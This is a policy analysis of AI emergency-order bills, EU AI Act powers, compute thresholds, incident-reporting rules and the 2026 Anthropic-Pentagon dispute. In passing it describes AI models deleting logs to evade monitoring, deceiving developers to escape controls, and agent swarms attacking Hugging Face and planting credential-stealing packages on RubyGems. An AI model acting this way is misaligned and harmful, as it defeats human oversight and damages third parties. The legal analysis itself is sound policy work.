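| 20 | A very fast court might have paused the order by now. | $600 million |
| 60 | This is A's last day to seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. | $1.8 billion |
| 180 | The order still stands unless the secretary or the court has lifted it. | $5.4 billion |

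Asking the secretary to reconsider is of little use to A, since the secretary signed the order and can reject the request by doing nothing. A's best move is to ask the D.C. Circuit for a stay on the first day. The bill does not require A to ask the secretary first, and it does not forbid the court from granting a stay. But it sets no deadline for the judges and does not require the secretary to show A the evidence. The secretary must send Congress a report on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline for that either.

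A could also ignore the order and risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day, imposed after notice and a chance to be heard. A company losing $30 million a day by obeying might find the penalty cheaper, although the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the order. For a company with AI revenue of $500 million a year, the smallest the bill covers, the maximum penalty is more than 14 times its daily AI revenue. Such a company would have to obey even a plainly abusive order while it waited for the court.

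### H.R. 9925: the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act gives the secretary of commerce a similar power but puts more limits on it. The limits described here come from the July text. Rep. Lori Trahan outlined a revision on November 19, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no new bill text had followed.

The secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons, serious misconduct without human oversight, or a model that escapes control. An assistant cheating on a programming test would not meet this standard. The standard would let an honest official act before anyone was hurt, which the AI Kill Switch Act often would not allow.

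The word "imminent" restricts the secretary less than it seems to, because the FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". The risk has to exist now, but the disaster may be years away. If A's own safety report admits that its model might seriously help an attacker, the secretary could quote the report as evidence of a present risk. B could avoid supplying such evidence by writing a less candid report.

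An order can begin as provisional, which requires only a preliminary determination. The secretary must first give A notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary decides in writing that there is no time. A then has ten days to apply for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the application to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the secretary must give A all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. However, the secretary may choose an officer to run the hearing, so A would have to persuade the department that accused it.

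A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. If A applies for a hearing on day 1 and the secretary takes the full 30 days, the order ends by day 38. While a provisional order is in force, the secretary can replace it with a final order, which needs a written finding of fact and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew a final order. Each renewal can last up to 90 days and needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. Every order must state the criteria for ending it, and the secretary must lift it once A meets them or the risk has passed.

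A can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days of the filing. The judge may overturn an order that is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Unusually, the same test applies to a stay. A judge can normally pause an order on finding that a challenge is likely to succeed, but under this bill A would apparently have to show that the order is unlawful.

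The biggest gap is that no court may review a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one. A secretary who never issued a final order would therefore never have to defend the provisional one against an ordinary legal challenge. The provisional order could keep A's model offline for 38 to 45 days before lapsing, which would cost A $1.14 billion to $1.35 billion. The secretary could issue another against the same or a substantially similar use only if the facts were materially different, which they might be for A's next model.

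The bill makes an exception for claims that the section itself, or "the structure or authority of the Secretary under this Act", violates the Constitution. A can therefore go to court at once to argue that Congress cannot give the secretary such a power, but the exception may not cover a retaliation claim, in which A argues that the secretary used a valid power to punish it for a lawsuit. Judges might read the exception broadly, because they are reluctant to conclude that Congress has closed the courts to constitutional claims. Congress could remove the doubt by adding "or its use in a particular case".

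The evidence rules have a smaller gap. The secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making the formal finding for a final order, but only if the secretary has already published methods for assessing such risks, and nothing requires the secretary to publish any. An official who wanted more discretion could publish none, and A would then have no official test for comparing its model with B's.

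Congress would learn more than the public. The secretary must send four committees a copy of each order and its basis within three days, and report to them at least twice a year on the department's use of the power. The secretary must publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. Customers would notice that A's model was gone, but they might have to trust the government's account of why.

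### Whether the FRONTIER Act would close the other routes

The AI Kill Switch Act would not change the executive's existing powers over AI companies. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, makes its emergency orders the "exclusive means" by which anyone in the executive branch, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order that breaks this rule is unenforceable, and the developer may sue immediately. A developer could therefore challenge an improper export-control order in court sooner than a provisional order issued under the FRONTIER Act.

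But whether the clause applies depends on the government's ground for acting. A *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan likewise describes it as the only route for restrictions "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds". An official who honestly gives a safety reason has to follow the new procedure, but one who gives another reason may escape it. If the true reason is a grudge, even proof of the grudge would not bring the action under the clause, because the action does not rest on catastrophic risk. The company would need some other law to challenge it.

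The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic is a useful test of the FRONTIER Act. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of Rozenshtein's analysis, the order required the company to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at that scale, so the models went offline everywhere. Had the Act been in force, the company would have had to show that the order rested at least in substantial part on an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic would have had a good case if officials had feared that foreign users would launch devastating cyberattacks. But the Commerce Department could have answered that it was only keeping advanced technology from foreign rivals, as export controls have long done.

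Procurement bans would be even harder to reach. A federal agency that stops buying A's model does not stop A from selling it to everyone else, and agencies must be free to choose their suppliers. Ordering all government contractors to drop A's model comes closer to restricting its release. Even then, officials could call A an unreliable supplier without mentioning catastrophe.

Congress could write the clause to apply based on an order's effect, whatever reason officials gave. For example, it could forbid the executive branch to make a frontier model unavailable to the American public except through an emergency order. This would have covered the June shutdown and would probably cover a ban on contractors broad enough to drive the model off the market. Ordinary purchasing decisions would remain unrestricted. But an official with a serious security reason short of an imminent catastrophe might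 have no way to act. Congress would therefore need exceptions, which a hostile official would try to use.

### The European Commission's powers

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to request that a developer restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that ignores the request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

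The condition for a recall is loose. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Under the article, a restriction or recall need only meet the general test of being "necessary and appropriate", though EU courts would also require it to be proportionate.

The procedure gives the company more protection. The Commission must state its grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, although it can skip this step in an emergency. It may also open a dialogue in which the company offers commitments, which the Commission can make binding before it closes the case. Such a dialogue can settle a real safety problem quickly, but because the talks are private, the Commission could also demand more from A than from B. The company can challenge the measure in the EU's General Court, but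 the measure stays in force unless the court suspends it.

No single national leader can dismiss the official in charge, so a personal grudge is harder to act on than in Washington. The Commission could still be tempted to go easier on a European developer than on an American one. Companies that build products on a model may complain to the Commission about its developer, and a panel of independent experts may alert the Commission to a dangerous model. If the Commission ignores them, neither can order a recall themselves.

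### How the texts compare

The FRONTIER Act, too, would make favoritism harder to hide. The largest developers would have to hire independent auditors licensed by the Commerce Department, and an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. State attorneys general could sign up to receive these referrals. They could not order B's model off the market, but they would know that the secretary had been warned and had not acted.

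In the table below, a 2 means a hostile official would need help from someone outside the executive to get around the limit, a 1 means the text would slow or expose the official, and a 0 means it offers little or no protection. Anthropic's scores assume that Congress adopts all three of the company's safeguards. The scores do not measure how well a text would stop a dangerous model. Adding them up would be misleading, because an official may need only one weak point.

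| Text | Who decides? | On what evidence? | How fast does the harm fall? | Who can reverse it? | Who can act if the executive does not? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | **0** Energy secretary | **0** Any unmet request for "necessary" material | **0** At once, with no time limit | **1** Courts, under general law only | **0** Nobody under the bill |
| Anthropic's framework | **2** A judge, except at first in emergencies | **1** Four listed violations, some of them matters of judgment | **1** After a ruling, or at once in an emergency | **2** Courts, with fast review | **1** States, under laws that Congress leaves in place |
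| H.R. 9917 | **0** Homeland security secretary | **0** Any unintended goal | **0** At once, with no end date | **1** D.C. Circuit, with no deadline | **0** Nobody under the bill |
| H.R. 9925 | **0** Commerce secretary | **1** A defined risk, with a written finding only for final orders | **1** At once, for up to 45 days before a final order | **1** District court, mostly after a final order | **1** Auditors and states can learn of a danger but cannot order a shutdown |
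| EU AI Act | **1** European Commission | **1** Stated grounds under a loose test | **1** Usually after ten working days' notice | **1** EU courts, with no automatic pause | **1** Experts and business customers can raise an alarm |

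## Compute thresholds and incident reporting: what the texts would allow

An official who wants to protect company B from a safety law could try to keep B outside its scope. A compute threshold seems to be a good defense against this, because legislators choose the number before anyone knows which models will exceed it, and nobody has to judge whether a model is dangerous. If company A used 2 × 10^26 operations to train its model and B used 3 × 10^26, a threshold of 10^26 covers both, regardless of what the president thinks of either company.

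Someone has to count the operations, decide which kinds of training to include, revise the compute threshold as technology changes, and deal with dangerous models that fall below it. Each of these tasks can give officials back some of the discretion that a numerical threshold seems to remove.

### Who counts the operations

The California, New York and Illinois laws count fine-tuning and other later training toward the compute total, since a developer could otherwise stay below the 10^26 threshold by splitting one long training run into two. None of the laws specifies how to calculate the total. Each developer calculates its own, and an official who doubts the result needs the company's records to check it.

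Suppose B downloads a free model that another company trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. If B has to count the other company's training, its total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold. If not, its total is 2 × 10^25, well below it. SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, could support either reading. A court would probably not let an official apply one reading to A and the other to B, but the official can avoid choosing a reading for B by never asking for its figures.

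Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, raises a similar problem. The new model may be nearly as capable as the stronger one after far less training. The state laws do not mention distillation, and on the most natural reading they do not count the computation used to train the stronger model. CSIS reports that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million to train. Legislators dropped the provision, probably because other techniques could also produce small but powerful models. The European Commission's guidelines are broader. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a smaller variant of a general-purpose model also counts as general-purpose if the larger model met the test. The variant is then subject to the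 EU's basic duties, but not automatically to the stricter ones for the most powerful models.

Outsiders can rarely check these sums. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On those estimates, the state laws would cover only OpenAI and xAI. Only the developers know the true figures, which may differ. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that public data does not show whether the internal OpenAI model behind most of July's attack on Hugging Face was above 10^26. If a regulator left B off its list, a journalist would have trouble proving the omission was wrong.

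The European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) lets the Commission assess a model's computation using the estimated cost, time or energy of its training. This helps when a company hides its records, but rough estimates leave room for favoritism. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, an official could place any model trained with between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 operations on either side of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

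The Institute for Law & AI proposes changing SB 53 so that the count would matter less. A company that had trained one frontier model would have to report serious incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, including those below the threshold. Officials would then need to establish only once that B was a frontier developer, and B could not avoid reporting an incident by arguing that the model involved was below the threshold.

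### Who can change the number

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as more models exceed it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of those models will be ordinary products by 2030.

California leaves the revision to its Legislature. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and must favor definitions that outsiders can verify, but it cannot change the number itself. New York and Illinois also ask their regulators to recommend updates, beginning in 2028 and 2029. A governor who wanted to spare B would therefore have to persuade legislators to pass a new law in public. Because this process is slow, a dangerous small model could stay outside the law for a year or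 more.

New York's regulator has more discretion over what it requires of companies already covered. The RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate bill (2026), lets the regulator consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. Any such requirement would apply to all of them, but officials could choose one that would be expensive only for A.

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which bring the stricter duties for "systemic risk". The Commission can change this threshold by itself through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers that the EU's legislators have given it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold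 to ease the burden on local firms. If the largest European model had used 4 × 10^25 operations and its American rivals more than 10^26, a new threshold of 5 × 10^25 would free the European company from the presumption without naming it.

There are also honest reasons to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would soon pass it and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Bertuzzi reported that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. An old, low threshold can itself lead to favoritism, because if it covers far more companies than the Commission can supervise, officials must choose which ones to examine. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities,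 but places the criteria for systemic risk among the tasks that could wait.

The American executive order of June 2026 gives the executive branch even more freedom. As Crowell & Moring notes, it sets no compute threshold for its voluntary program and leaves the matter to the director of the National Security Agency, whom the president can fire.

### Designating smaller models and releasing larger ones

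The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, because a threshold with no exceptions would miss a small model that helps people make weapons. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a high-impact model. A developer above the threshold can also try to show that its model poses no systemic risk. An official who disliked A could use the first procedure to bring A under the stricter duties and the second to exempt B from them. Both decisions would need reasons, and A could challenge its designation in court, but the outcome would depend on a judgment about capabilities rather than a count of operations.

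California considered a weaker version. According to CSIS, an early draft of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the Legislature if smaller developers might create a catastrophic risk. The attorney general could have proposed a solution but could not have extended the law to those developers without the Legislature's agreement.

H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act before the U.S. Congress, goes much further than EU law. The secretary of homeland security would have to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The secretary would consider the burden on small businesses, national security, the capabilities of the technology and "such other factors as the Secretary determines relevant". The definitions would also determine which companies the secretary could order to shut down a model.

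The bill's starting definition sets its threshold in dollars rather than operations. It covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing cloud price, which the secretary determines. Cloud prices vary with the chip, the length of the contract and the date, so several figures could be reasonable. Suppose A used 45 million hours on one kind of chip and B used 60 million hours on another. At $2.20 an hour for A's chip and $1.70 for B's, A's computing costs $99 million and B's $102 million, so the bill covers only B's model. If the secretary raises the first price by five cents and lowers the second by five cents, A's total rises to $101.25 million and B's falls to $99 million, so the bill covers only A's model.

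The choice of revenue test can have the same effect. The state laws look at a company's total revenue, while H.R. 9917 looks at revenue from the covered technology. Suppose A sells nothing but AI, and B is a conglomerate that mostly sells other things:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from AI | $900 million | $400 million |
| Total revenue | $900 million | $50 billion |
| Covered if the test is $500 million from AI? | Yes | No |
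| Covered if the test is $1 billion in total? | No | Yes |

A secretary could defend the first test as a measure of how widely people use the technology and the second as a way to spare smaller companies. Such a rule normally requires public notice, a chance to comment and an explanation, so A could object and later sue. The maneuver would therefore be easier to notice than a decision not to investigate B. But A might have trouble proving that the secretary chose the test because it would catch A.

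Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests a test that is harder to manipulate in this way. It would cover developers whose models need more than 10^25 operations and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If B spent $3 billion on AI research, it would be covered despite its low AI revenue. The framework also calls for an agency to review the criteria every year, with safeguards against "overbroad discretion", but does not specify who could change them.

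The table also includes the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Reps. Obernolte and Trahan released this discussion draft around the time of the June executive order.

| Text | Size of model | Size of company | Who can change the coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in total revenue for the heavier duties | The state legislature |
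| Great American AI Act draft | Over 10^26 operations | Over $50 million in revenue, with heavier duties for large developers | Congress, though the commerce secretary could define a "substantial" change to a model |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | No test | The European Commission |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 operations | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Left open, with yearly agency review |
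| H.R. 9917 | Over $100 million of computing | At least $500 million from the covered technology | The homeland security secretary |

### How a report can hurt the company that files it

Incident reporting depends on companies telling officials about their own failures. Suppose A's and B's models both delete records of their actions to hide them from a monitoring system. Under H.R. 9917, this is a covered incident, and each company must report it to the secretary within 15 days of learning of it. If A reports on day 10 and B never reports, the secretary has A's own statement that an incident occurred, which is the finding a shutdown order requires, but no evidence against B.

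B can safely stay silent only while the secretary chooses not to pursue it. The bill lets the secretary subpoena documents and impose a penalty of up to $2 million for each day of a violation. If B's report was due on day 15 and the secretary discovers the incident on day 100, the penalty could reach $170 million, assuming each day without a report counts as a day of violation. The secretary could therefore punish B for failing to report or A for what it reported.

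The bill softens this a little. A trivial violation does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery, and the secretary must consider voluntary disclosure when setting a penalty. But the secretary decides what is trivial. These provisions also concern penalties, so they would not stop a shutdown order based on A's report.

The bill's broad definition makes the problem worse. If A reported every case of a model pursuing an unintended goal, it would give the secretary thousands of possible grounds for an order. If it reported only the serious cases, the secretary could penalize it for omitting the rest.

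The state laws use a narrower definition with four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

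Officials would find it hard to invent an incident of the first three kinds, because each requires that someone has already suffered harm. The Institute for Law & AI criticizes this requirement because a foreign government could steal a model's weights without triggering a report if nobody was hurt. The fourth kind requires no harm, but the Institute argues that no developer can judge with confidence whether a deception shows a "materially increased" risk. Company A might report such an event out of caution, while company B might decide it did not qualify. An official could accept B's judgment and later punish company C for making the same one.

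The Institute would replace much of this judgment with observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or launching a cyberattack by itself. Honest officials would hear of dangers before anyone was hurt, and favoritism would be easier to prove. Some of its other proposals would give officials more discretion. California's emergency office could add kinds of reportable incident by regulation and compel records and testimony. Companies would also have to report any other event they considered important to public safety. The Institute thinks this last duty is clear enough because it depends on the company's own opinion, but an official with access to A's internal messages could look for one employee who had called an unreported event serious.

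### Deadlines and penalties

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours, starting when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also gives them 72 hours, starting from a reasonable belief. CSIS lists 15 days for Illinois, but the enacted law sets the deadline at 72 hours. All three states give developers one day to warn an appropriate authority when someone could soon be killed or badly hurt.

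A short deadline gives honest officials time to act, but it also creates disputes about when the reporting period began. Suppose an engineer at A raises a concern on Monday, managers confirm the incident on Friday morning, and A reports it on Sunday. The report is well within California's 15 days. In New York, an official could argue that the engineer's concern was enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, which would make the report three days late. If B reported on the same schedule, the official could count from the managers' confirmation and treat the report as on time.

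The first report may also be wrong, because a company may not yet understand an incident after three days. The state laws let developers amend their reports and excuse misleading statements about catastrophic risk if they were reasonable and made in good faith. None of the laws stops officials from using a report against the company that filed it. For example, if A's published safety plan promised to suspend any model that evaded monitoring, and its report showed that it had kept such a model running, the state could seek a fine for breaking the plan.

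The fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and they are small for companies of that size. The maximum is $1 million for a violation in California and $3 million for a repeated violation in New York and Illinois. Smaller frontier developers must also report, although they don't face these fines. The larger danger for A is that its report could reach a federal official with stronger powers.

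In all three states, members of the public can also report incidents. Officials must review developers' reports, but under the laws they only "may" review those from the public. If A reported its own failure and a member of the public reported B's, officials would have to review the first report but could lawfully ignore the second.

| Text | Usual deadline | What a company must report | Who receives it |
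|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Four kinds of incident, mostly after actual harm | State emergency office |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | The same four kinds | An office in the state's financial regulator |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | The same four kinds | State emergency agency and attorney general |
| Great American AI Act draft | 15 days | Incidents without actual harm too, but not a model's deception of its developer | A center in the Commerce Department |
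| Anthropic's framework | 15 days | Much the same as the states, but theft of weights counts without injury | A government agency, with copies to other agencies and national laboratories |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Serious incidents, under a disputed definition | The Commission's AI Office |
| H.R. 9917 | 15 days | Any covered incident, including an unintended goal | Homeland security secretary |

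### The EU's uncertain duty

The EU's voluntary code of practice gives more exact deadlines than the AI Act. CSIS lists them as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It is less clear which incidents a developer must report.

The Institute for Law & AI traces the problem to legislators first writing the act for AI systems with a particular purpose, then adding rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The duty to report serious incidents applies to the most powerful models, but the definition of a serious incident still refers to systems. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.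 DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of its terms are vague or undefined. The Commission has drafted guidance on the definition, but Freshfields points out that the draft covers only high-risk systems and leaves out the separate duty on general-purpose models.

Whether the act requires a report of the attack on Hugging Face depends on how it is interpreted. About 1,200 agents running on OpenAI's models took part in the incident, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Yet the Institute finds that a literal reading of the act might not require a report, because the attack damaged no physical property and Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure. Under the Commission's guidelines, serious cybersecurity breaches are also reportable, but the guidelines do not bind the courts. The main model involved was also internal, and OpenAI had never put it on the EU market. The Institute thinks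 the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9 while the incident was under way, brings the case more clearly within the act.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. According to the Institute, OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of Ruby software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords or other credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain the missing reports, but it does not establish that OpenAI broke the law.

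This uncertainty would help an official who wanted to treat companies differently. The official could use the Commission's broad reading to accuse A of hiding an incident like the one at RubyGems, and accept the literal reading as an excuse from B. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That protects A from the claim that it confessed by reporting, but officials can still use the facts in the report.

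The Institute wants the AI Office to clarify the definition and to promise to place more trust in companies that report all their incidents. A clearer definition would reduce officials' discretion. The promise might encourage candor, but officials would decide which companies had earned their trust, so they could also use it to favor B.

### Confidentiality and leaks

All three state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, and H.R. 9917 would do the same for nonpublic information that companies submit. These exemptions are reasonable because a report may describe a weakness that attackers could use, and a company will write more frankly if its competitors cannot read the report.

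Secrecy also prevents outsiders from comparing how officials treat two companies. If companies A and B report the same fault but officials investigate only A, that company may never learn about B's report. California will start publishing summaries that combine the incidents and leave out the names in 2027, followed by New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. A summary that counts two incidents and one investigation would not identify the company that officials spared.

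Officials can also choose who sees a report. In California and Illinois, they may send it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. New York lets its office share reports with other government bodies "at their discretion". A state official could therefore send A's report to Washington and withhold B's. The EU can also share information with American regulators, so a report that A filed in Brussels might reach an American official who is hostile to A.

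An official could also describe A's incident to a journalist. A records exemption lets an agency refuse a request for a document, but it does not by itself punish an official who leaks one. Trade secret laws might punish the leak if A could identify the source. Meanwhile, A could not show that B had reported five similar incidents.

Publishing every incident report would let outsiders compare how firms were treated, but it would make firms less candid and weaken security. It might be better to give an independent inspector every report and a record of how officials responded. The inspector could check whether similar incidents were treated similarly and publish the findings without the technical details.

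### Would the aviation system work for AI?

In American aviation, one agency collects safety reports and another enforces the rules. Since 1976, NASA has collected accounts of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. It removes identifying details before sharing what it learns with the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA generally cannot use a report to punish its author unless it involves an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it normally waives the penalty if the person broke the rule unintentionally, reported it within ten days and has a clean recent record.

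The Institute for Law & AI mentions aviation's "safe harbor" as a possible model for the EU. A safe harbor for AI would remove one reason for A to stay silent, because A's own reports could no longer be used as evidence to fine it. But some of the aviation system's strengths depend on features of that industry.

Removing names from reports protects pilots when thousands of them make similar mistakes. There are only a few frontier developers, and a report about 1,200 agents attacking Hugging Face would identify OpenAI at once. Having NASA collect the reports instead of the enforcing agency also offers limited protection against a president, because NASA belongs to the executive branch and the president can dismiss its head. A similar system for AI would need a legal ban on passing identified reports to enforcers, and preferably a collector outside the president's control.

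The immunity is a harder problem because A might report that a model already on sale can help people make a biological weapon. Waiving a pilot's penalty does not leave a dangerous aircraft in the air, but immunity from withdrawal orders would leave the public in danger. If the immunity covered only fines, a hostile official could still use the report to take A's most valuable product off the market.

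One solution is to have a serious report trigger the same test for every company. When A reported a dangerous flaw, the collector would check comparable models from B and C for it and send all the failures to the enforcer together. A would still risk losing its model, but its honesty would no longer give B an advantage. In an emergency, the collector could send A's name and report to the enforcer at once and test the other models afterward. The extra tests would cost money, and B might resist giving the collector access. The solution would fail if officials could ignore the results for B.

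Aviation's immunity does not cover deliberate violations, and an AI law would probably have to exclude them too. An official would then decide whether A had released a flawed model by mistake or had known about the flaw. Because developers test their models extensively and record what they find, the official could often point to an early warning in A's files and call the violation deliberate.

The wording of these laws cannot show how officials or companies would behave. An official might never use a vague definition against a critic, and a company might report everything despite the risk. OpenAI's silence about RubyGems could reflect fear of punishment, an honest reading of the law or an oversight. There is also little past experience to judge from. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had required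 incident reports for general-purpose AI. The Illinois and New York laws both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

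## What happened in the United States in 2026

In the two main disputes of 2026, officials acted against Anthropic under laws that Congress had written for other purposes. In March, the Pentagon used procurement law to exclude Anthropic's Claude models from military systems. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls against the company, and Anthropic took its two newest models offline for everyone. The government cited security both times. Anthropic called the first action retaliation and denied that the flaw behind the second justified a recall.

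### How a contract dispute became a security matter

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not technically enforce these terms, because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude or switch the model off.

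In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract, regardless of supplier.

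Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department keep a supplier's products out of sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

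The next afternoon, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the supporting four-page memo afterward, on Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. In a March 4 email to Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating, Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here."

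Civilian agencies began dropping Claude within hours. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what might happen to them if they kept working with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. The government replied that the company's valuation had risen and that it still had its federal contracts. Lin said this was because she had blocked the measures in March.

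### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. It filed both cases on March 9. The California suit challenged the designation under Section 3252, the president's ban, and Hegseth's order to contractors. The case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, challenged the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

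| Date | Event | Days since March 3 |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Lin blocks the Section 3252 designation, the president's ban and the order to contractors | 23 |
| April 8 | The D.C. Circuit refuses to pause the designation under the 2018 act | 36 |
| June 3 | Hegseth refuses to reconsider | 92 |
| August 27 | Lin rules that the measures before her were unlawful retaliation | 177 |
| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the designation under the 2018 act, 2–1 | 206 |

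Lin moved quickly, but her March order did not take effect until about 30 days after the designation. She had put it on hold for a week so that the government could appeal, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026) reports. The government appealed but did not ask the higher court for an emergency pause. The order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, so Anthropic was not guaranteed to get its military business back.

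The judges in Washington weighed the delay differently when they refused a stay. They set the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They sped up the case and heard it in May, but still took 170 days from refusing the stay to rule against Anthropic.

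The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not fit that definition. The 2018 act refers to "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read this as not requiring a bad motive. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252's narrower definition.

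The Pentagon lost under the narrow law but kept its designation of Anthropic under the broad one, the 2018 act. A limit in one law does little if officials can use a broader law for the same purpose. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Emil Michael said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" even after Lin, a federal judge, had ruled against the Pentagon. The designation under the 2018 act was outside her case and still in force, so his statement did not defy her ruling.

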